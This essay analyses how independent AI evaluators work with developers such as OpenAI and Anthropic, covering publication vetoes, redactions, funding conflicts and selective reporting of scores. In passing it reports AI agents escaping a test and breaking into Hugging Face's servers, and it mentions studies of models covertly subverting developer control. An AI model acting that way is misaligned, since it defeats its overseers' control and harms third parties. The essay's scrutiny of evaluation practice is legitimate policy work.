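In August 2025 METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, then OpenAI's new flagship model. METR had tested the model before release and estimated that it would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person roughly two and a quarter hours. OpenAI had answered METR's questions about how it trained the model. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this condition in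 the report.

Several other groups tested GPT-5 for OpenAI on subjects such as deception, laboratory planning and hacking. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. An evaluator can therefore choose its own tests and still need permission to publish its findings.

A veto can affect a report even if the developer never uses it. An author who needs a company's approval before launch day has a reason to leave out the sentence most likely to delay that approval. There is no sign that METR did this in its GPT-5 report, but a reader could not tell if it had.

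An evaluator can reduce this doubt by describing what happened during the review, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. They report that Anthropic removed nothing and that its comments led only to minor changes, and they changed none of their conclusions. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was less confidential material to dispute than in a longer investigation.

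This statement is about as reassuring as a report subject to a veto can offer, but readers see such a statement only if the developer allows publication. If Anthropic had blocked the review, the account of how it used its veto would not have been published either.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had more freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which it published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

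None of the four companies had a right to approve that public report, so they could dispute METR's conclusions but not block them. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date, as a courtesy and explicitly as notice. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

But the companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. At any point before they approved the disclosure of their information, they could leave the project without the public being told.

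Although the companies had no right to approve the report, these powers together gave each one something close to a veto over its own part, provided it acted early enough. If a company read its private report and found that the most damaging conclusion rested on its internal records, it could refuse to release them, or it could leave and the public would never learn that it had taken part. It could not wait for the final draft and then pull out, and it could not stop METR from writing about the other three companies.

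The four companies that METR names all stayed. Readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left, so it is harder to know how representative the results are.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It concedes that this judgment was subjective and that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report.

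METR also admits that it sometimes withheld unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It rarely contested redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It says it made these choices partly because it needed to stay on good terms with the companies.

METR's omissions are partly ordinary care, because an evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend. They would be more worrying if METR had been readier to include weak claims that flattered a company, and METR does not say whether it held those claims to the same standard. No contract could have revealed the omissions, because METR never put the claims in a draft for a company to redact. Readers know about them only because METR chose to disclose them.

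METR stands by its conclusions. It considers the terms a meaningful improvement on agreements that required approval, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

In October 2026 Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can require only narrow redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports that the company can't block publication.

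The new terms do not cover everyone who evaluates Anthropic. The company also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues' review came out five days after the announcement but was still subject to a veto, because METR had taken on the work before the terms were announced. Readers therefore have to check the terms of each report, since they can differ even between reports by the same evaluator on the same developer.

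Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These categories are sensible, but they can cover a lot of information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR writes that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the report, a much broader right than the October announcement suggests. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this so that confidential details would not speed up its competitors' work.

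Both descriptions of Anthropic's rights may be fair. A rule of removing only the secrets useful to competitors is narrow. But a report on how the company does research so quickly will consist largely of such secrets, so the rule can still remove most of the evidence.

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, even where it disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR no longer had to rely on Anthropic's goodwill to publish that finding, which Anthropic could have blocked under a full veto.

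### OpenAI's terms for four evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each got a different task.

Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, planned to place six people at OpenAI for four months. METR was to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Transluce was to spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, was to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

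*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The other three arrangements are closer to independent evaluation, and Apollo and Transluce have published many of their terms.

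**Redaction.** According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms are similar, but OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is useful but hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about an internal system will nearly always rest on confidential information, so OpenAI will usually also have a legitimate reason to request its removal.

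OpenAI can ask evaluators to postpone publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A delay is reasonable for a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. It is harder to justify if the evaluator finds that OpenAI's training rewarded deception, because readers can't exploit that and the repair might take months. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research in October came out on 5 November, so any delay there was short.

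Apollo can't publish a claim just because a member of OpenAI's staff made it. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system was switched off for a week during training. Apollo has to establish this independently, perhaps from the system's logs, or get a formal attestation from OpenAI that it is true. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

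The rule guards against rumours and honest mistakes, since one engineer may not know that a second monitor was running. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if no records prove it.

Apollo's access to staff is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint would therefore have to tell the company about it first, or at least disclose that there was something to discuss.

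OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat. Only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses internally and has not released, but it is not allowed to publish any results about it. Apollo's second report is supposed to cover how models behave inside OpenAI, so OpenAI does not seem to have imposed the same ban on every evaluator.

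The ban seriously restricts a programme that OpenAI set up mainly to examine models during training and internal use. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on a released model but missed deception in a stronger internal one, it could publish only the first result. It could tell readers that the restriction had affected its conclusions, but probably not how.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

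This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because a committee outside OpenAI's management will see the missing evidence, including the results on internal models. The committee is still part of OpenAI, and the public will have to trust it to act on what it reads.

These restrictions would be worse if evaluators had to keep them secret. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the agreement. METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

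The following table orders the main agreements by how much control the developer has over the evaluator's report. METR's Frontier Risk Report appears twice because the companies had different powers at different stages.

| Developer's control | Example | What the developer can do | What readers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Frontier Risk Report, final draft | Comment for a week | Which companies took part and saw the draft |
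| Redaction in fixed categories | Anthropic's announced terms for METR, October 2026 | Require narrow redactions | Whether redactions affected the findings |
| Broad redaction or delay | OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Seek removal of any non-public information, ask for a delay, and bar results on internal-only models | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
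| Silent withdrawal | Frontier Risk Report, before disclosure | Leave without an announcement | Nothing about a company that left |
| Full approval | METR's GPT-5 report, 2025 | Stop the report | The approval condition, if the report appears |

The order is only rough, because a company that can leave silently has no power over what an evaluator writes about others, and a company with a full veto may never use it. METR's November assessment of Anthropic would fit best in the third row, but Anthropic's announcement belongs in the second.

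### Apollo's complaint about its access

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the programme, Apollo used its right to discuss the programme's limits. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training".

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision in public during their talks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) gives both accounts and reports that the talks were continuing on 5 December.

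The November announcement partly supports each side. OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages, so Chen could reasonably describe the access as a beginning. But even for the first stage, OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with monitoring systems and records of suspicious behaviour. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo received access to one part of one model's training, which is less than OpenAI had promised. OpenAI might reply that the word "selected" let it choose what to share.

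The scope matters because Apollo had agreed to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not make them do it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

Apollo had access to part of one model's training, so it could examine some of the evidence for the first claim. It could say very little about the third claim, because that would have required records of how models behaved in everyday use. In a memo, Nightingale similarly described the access as insufficient to assess the claims.

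Apollo Research had reservations from the start. In September it had set out its standards in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. It warned then that such work might achieve little if evaluators lacked access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the OpenAI pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

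On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from the promise. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, defended the programme as giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. That description can be true of the materials OpenAI has chosen to share, even if an employee could see much more.

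The dispute suggests that a right to describe limits can be useful long before a report appears. Without it, readers might have learned only in the spring that Apollo could not test most of the claims, or had to infer it from what was missing. The dispute also suggests that using the right can strain the relationship, since OpenAI objected to the public complaint itself and disputed its accuracy.

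### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

OpenAI staff had already got into trouble over contact with outsiders. In the autumn of 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

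Korbak said he had been told that the reason was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July attack in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators on that investigation, and said talking to METR was his job.

Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to a letter the three published, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

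OpenAI has not publicly explained which information the researchers mishandled or how. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) also reports the researchers' view that work with outside safety groups was part of their roles. Even if it was, they could still have told an evaluator something they were supposed to keep secret. It is equally possible that the rules were unclear, or that OpenAI enforced them more strictly against people who had become inconvenient.

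The effect on evaluators may be much the same whoever is right. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had handled their dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking freely. An engineer who has seen a technical contact lose a job over conversations with METR will probably be more careful when talking to Apollo, and the evaluator's right to publish does not protect that engineer. With clear written rules about what staff may tell an approved evaluator, the company could protect its secrets and employees would know when they could speak safely.

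### AEF-1 and the UK's AI Security Institute

OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a standard for outside evaluations more generally, AEF-1, which sets out the minimum conditions under which an evaluator should work. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in its final report.

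When reports follow a shared standard and cover access, payment and redaction under the same headings, readers can more easily notice what an evaluator has left out and compare Transluce's terms with another evaluator's. The standard alone does not give evaluators more power. Transluce can fully document the ban on publishing internal-only results and still be bound by it. Evaluators would gain power only if enough of them refused work on terms below a common minimum, and a developer could respond by hiring one that accepts less.

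The UK's AI Security Institute does not always name the models it evaluates. Its joint report with CAISI named Kimi K3. In May 2024 it released results for five public models under colour names, so readers could see that the models were easy to jailbreak but not which company had made each one.

Developers also report some of the institute's findings themselves. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that it had worked with the UK and US institutes, METR and Apollo. OpenAI includes their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

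This gives OpenAI a good deal of control, because it decides what is relevant and how to word it. A reader of a system card has no independent report to compare it with unless the evaluator also publishes one. The arrangement is less troubling for a government institute than for a nonprofit, since the institute can take a worrying result to ministers even if it is never published, but that doesn't help a customer deciding whether to buy the model.

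### Whether describing the redactions is enough

Evaluators who accept redactions usually insist on the right to say that material was removed. They argue that this disclosure lets readers discount the report and makes developers hesitate to remove evidence. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is a good test of this argument because METR had that right and used it fully.

In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times.

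At 1.97 times the normal speed, a company would make 23.6 months of progress in a year, about 11 days less than the 24 months it would make at exactly twice the speed. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Access to the private report and the right to discuss it clearly helped the public here, even though much of the evidence remained secret.

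METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. It also said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

To see why this matters, suppose a reader starts with a 50 per cent belief that the true acceleration is above two. The redacted evidence is an internal measurement that can be interpreted in two ways. On the first interpretation, the measurement is four times as likely if the acceleration is above two as if it is below. On the second, it is equally likely in both cases. By Bayes' rule, the reader's belief should rise to

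4 / (4 + 1) = 80 per cent

on the first interpretation, and stay at 50 per cent on the second.

If readers could see the measurement, they could decide which interpretation was better, or ask someone who understood such data. They can't do that if the evaluator says only that its conclusion depended on redacted evidence. The warning is the same whether the evaluator chose the first interpretation, chose the second or settled on 65 per cent as a compromise, so readers learn that they are relying on the evaluator's judgment but nothing that would help them check it.

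A description of what was redacted is much more useful when everyone agrees on how to get from the evidence to the conclusion. ARC Prize also keeps its puzzles hidden, but anyone marking the same answers would get the same score. Readers have to trust ARC Prize to run the test honestly, but they don't have to trust its interpretation of ambiguous data.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that assessments of catastrophic risk do not yet have settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgments they can't inspect. The METR case supports this, because other researchers can't improve on METR's method if the data are missing. If METR reported an acceleration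 of three next year, outsiders could not check whether it had measured the same thing.

In this case, the threat of embarrassment also did not stop Anthropic from removing most of the best evidence, even though it knew that METR could reveal the redactions. METR's right to reveal them may still have had some effect, because Anthropic might have removed even more under an agreement that kept the redactions secret.

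A developer can also avoid redactions by leaving evidence out of its report from the start. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which dealt with a different Anthropic report, did not assess whether the company had been right to leave out non-public evidence. An evaluator that may describe only a developer's redactions has no duty to mention evidence the developer never included.

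An evaluator's right to describe redactions is therefore useful, but it is not enough when the conclusion depends on judgment. Someone independent of both the evaluator and the developer should also be able to see the redacted evidence. OpenAI's committee does part of this for Transluce's report, and a government institute could do it more independently.

Developers could also agree to release redacted evidence on a fixed later date. Anthropic said it worried that the evidence would help its competitors, but the field moves so fast that most of the information will probably be of little use to them after a year or two. Other researchers could then check METR's reasoning, although the models it assessed would be long out of date.

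## The evaluator's money, staff and dependence on access

When a developer redacts the evidence, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgment. The evaluator's sources of income, its staff's past and future employers, and its need for future access to the developer's models can all affect that judgment.

### Fees, donations and free computing

Some evaluators charge the developer a fee. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research charges a fair market price and accepts no payment that depends on the result. It also refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. However, the developer still decides whether to hire Apollo again.

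Repeat hiring can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest and a conflict-of-interest form would show nothing wrong. Suppose ten evaluators estimate how often a model can break into a company network, and the true figure is 40 per cent. Their methods differ, so their usual estimates spread around 40 with a standard deviation of five points. The lowest of ten such estimates is typically about 1.5 standard deviations below the average. If the developer keeps hiring the evaluator with the lowest estimates, the published figure will be around 32 per cent.

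Developers can choose when outside assessors test their models and in how much depth. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes its members as engaging these assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

Donations are less direct. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, discloses that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. The companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce gives donors no editorial control, and some employees presumably donate because they want someone to watch their employer. But a harsh report on Anthropic could offend people who supplied nearly a third of Transluce's 2025 revenue, and the staff writing it would know that.

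The research nonprofit FAR.AI has a policy, *We are committed to transparency*, that allows at most 10 per cent of its revenue to come from for-profit AI developers or charities acting for them. Transluce would have met that limit easily in 2025, because its money came from the developers' employees.

Almost every evaluator of closed models uses free computing credits. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its October assessment but received free tokens, the units in which developers sell model use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). These gifts can be large. An attacker who stole METR's credits in March used about $600,000 worth.

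Credits can change a score even if they don't make the evaluator more lenient. If Alder gives an evaluator unlimited use of Heron and a competitor charges full price, the evaluator can afford to try more prompts and settings on Heron. Heron's best score will then probably be higher than the competitor's, even if the two models are equally good.

### Job offers, former employers and investors

The conflict rules in AEF-1, the evaluators' shared standard, cover anyone who works for the developer or a direct competitor while working on an evaluation. The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules miss someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month.

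In METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could truthfully answer no to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed this itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures. A contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report had previously worked at OpenAI, one of the four companies in the report. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

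An evaluator who hopes to join a company has a reason to choose the milder of two defensible wordings. Former employees may also still own shares, because AI companies often make staff wait before they can sell. But people who have worked inside a company know where to look for problems, and the field is too small to exclude everyone who has worked at a large developer without losing much of its expertise. It seems reasonable to keep people off evaluations of a recent or prospective employer only.

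An evaluator's investor may also compete with the developer being evaluated. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's stake could make an evaluator too harsh, but OpenAI probably has more reason to worry about its secrets leaking, since much of Goodfire's job is to help OpenAI debug its training.

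Two American heart associations have a rule that might suit such cases. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion of a medical guideline but can't vote on the recommendations to which those ties are relevant.

### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over an AI evaluator's funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and the best models at the time solved under 2 per cent of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

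Many of the mathematicians had not known about the arrangement either. In January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong raised it, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around when o3 launched. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

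Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch planned a holdout set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not get, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access at the outset. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

The released version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different setup, the released model was not the one from December, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. The score is therefore not evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

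The holdout set is also a fairly weak check for leaked solutions. If a model can solve 25 per cent of such problems without them, the standard error of the difference between its scores on 250 problems and on 50 held-out ones is 6.7 points. Leaked solutions would have to add about 13 points to the first score before the gap was clearly more than chance.

There is no sign that OpenAI's money changed any scores. But when OpenAI announced the record in December, it owned the test, could see most of the answers and had kept its role secret until that day. If Epoch had disclosed the arrangement in November, the mathematicians could have considered it when deciding whether to take part, and readers could have considered it when judging the 25 per cent score.

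### How evaluators handle conflicts

Under its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize Foundation lets AI companies donate money and credits, and promises to name every donor. METR's staff must write down each potential conflict of interest in full and then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment", according to the METR policy quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

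| Evaluator | Money and resources from developers | Rule for staff with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize Foundation | Donations and credits, all disclosed | Steps aside if they have shares, an advisory role, or a past or pending job at the company |
| Transluce | Employees' donations and credits; allows paid evaluations but has done none | Steps aside if they work for the company or have a significant financial interest, including through a spouse or dependant |
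| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees, but no other grants or investments | Steps aside if they have a financial interest |
| METR | Free tokens, but no cash | Applies the reasonable-outsider test |

ARC Prize's rule is the only one of these that expressly covers past and pending jobs, and it would have excluded the METR evaluator who was talking to Anthropic. But ARC Prize needs the rule less than METR does, because nobody has to judge whether a coloured grid is right. Its staff have more influence over the test setup than over the grading. Changing the setup raised one OpenAI model's ARC-AGI-3 score by about 30 points, so a sponsor would care a good deal about which score ARC Prize put first.

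The academics Todd Gureckis (New York University), Melanie Mitchell (Santa Fe Institute) and Vishal Misra (Columbia) review ARC Prize's methods. They could object to a rule that favoured sponsors, but they don't review every result, so they would probably not notice if the staff gave a sponsor's model an extra retry after a technical fault.

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its six-week assessment, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and desks. Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to take part and may be screened by it for conflicts of interest, so OpenAI helps decide who is independent enough to assess it. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI to agree to access for the next one, which puts it under pressure that a stricter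 rule about money or shares would not remove.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, its evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR and SecureBio are small nonprofits, so free credits and continued access matter to them. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell Claude to businesses, which gives Accenture a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

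### The case against METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give "employee-like access" to outside evaluators such as METR, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, objected on 16 September.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, for reasons that go well beyond fees:

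- METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them.
- METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens worth a great deal of money.
- It recently received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, paid for that programme. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.
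- Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the RAND money for METR but admits having no proof. The funding link is indirect, and METR seems to have cut most of its direct ties to Coefficient. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplies much of this money.

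The best reply is that METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic, which an evaluator that wanted only to please the company would not have done. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

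An earlier METR statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. This counters the charge that METR oversells itself, but it makes Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors harder to defend.

On staffing, Gyges is right about supervision but less so about research. METR's October assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That is a reasonable effort for one question about the speed of research, but far too little to monitor a company with thousands of employees.

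The strongest evidence for Gyges's view is METR's admission that it left some unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report, partly to stay on good terms with the companies. METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic, but it can't make Anthropic answer a question or change a decision. Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. This would be cheap, and because the test is what outsiders would think, it makes sense for an outsider to apply it.

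### Bank examiners

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners inside the largest national banks. The law lets these examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank can't make them leave. The agency can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives, and obstructing an examination is a crime. Gyges writes that bank regulators send people to prison, but that is the job of prosecutors and courts.

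METR has none of these powers. The European Commission comes closer, since it can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

Banks also fund the agency that supervises them, through compulsory charges. Industry money is less of a problem when a company can't withhold it after a bad report. US law also bars an examiner with continuing responsibility for a bank from working there for a year after leaving the agency, which would make job discussions like those at METR much harder.

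METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it publishes its conclusions. Examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, so depositors never read them. An AI examiner with full legal powers might well disclose less to the public than METR does, despite learning more.

### A pooled fund

A common fund could stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each large AI company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That would be $9.5 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

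Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. A fund would remove the incentive to overlook a paying client's problems. It would also prevent the drift from 40 to 32 per cent in the example of the ten evaluators, provided it assigned evaluators without regard to their past results.

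A company could pay into the fund and still refuse assessors access, or let them in and show them very little. Unless a government required contributions, the companies most worth examining might choose not to pay. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, so the developers' own association would help design it. Assessors could still hope for jobs at the companies they assess.

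### Accredited auditors and assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction. An accreditation programme would certify auditors, and a separate body would oversee them and could revoke their accreditation. This body would be modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American companies since the Enron scandal.

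Accreditation would give auditors something to lose by being too lenient, which they mostly lack now. But an accrediting body needs an agreed standard of good work, and Cotra considers talk of auditing premature while the methods are unsettled. An accreditor could already check an auditor's finances, security and record-keeping, but it would have trouble deciding whether METR had interpreted an ambiguous measurement correctly. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators that could gain business from accreditation, including METR, Apollo and Transluce.

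The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit relies on the company's word. Level 1 matches best practice in January 2026, when the paper came out, and mainly supports claims about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies.

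A label like this would help in a case such as Apollo's at OpenAI, because readers could see that Apollo had assessed part of one model's training and not the whole company. It would not make the auditor more independent, since an auditor who hoped for a job at OpenAI could still carry out a level 2 audit.

The paper suggests that governments require audits when buying AI, especially for defence and health, to give companies a reason to accept them. A developer that expelled its auditor could then lose government contracts. This is a much weaker threat than a bank examiner's, and it would mean little to a company with few government customers, but access would no longer depend entirely on the developer's goodwill.

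## How withheld results distort what the public sees

Even when an evaluator has no ties to a developer, the public can be misled if the developer decides which results are published. Every published score may come from a properly run and honestly reported test, but the bad scores are missing. A short calculation shows how much this selective publication can raise a score on a leaderboard.

### The best of 27 variants

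Suppose Alder has 27 versions of Heron that differ slightly in their final training. An evaluator tests all of them under code names, and Alder publishes only the highest score.

Each score depends partly on how good the version is and partly on luck, such as which questions came up. If the versions' true skill has standard deviation τ and the luck has standard deviation σ, the scores have standard deviation √(σ² + τ²). The highest of N scores is, on average, m of these standard deviations above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution (about 2.0 for 27 draws).

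Luck contributes σ² of the total variance, so on average it also accounts for a fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's lead. Multiplying that fraction by the lead, m√(σ² + τ²), gives the average overstatement:

mσ² / √(σ² + τ²)

Let σ be 10 points. If all 27 versions are equally good, τ is zero and the winner is the luckiest version. Alder then publishes a score about 20 points too high. If the versions differ in quality and τ is also 10, the winner scores about 28 points above the average version. About 14 of those points are real, because a better version is more likely to win, and the other 14 are luck.

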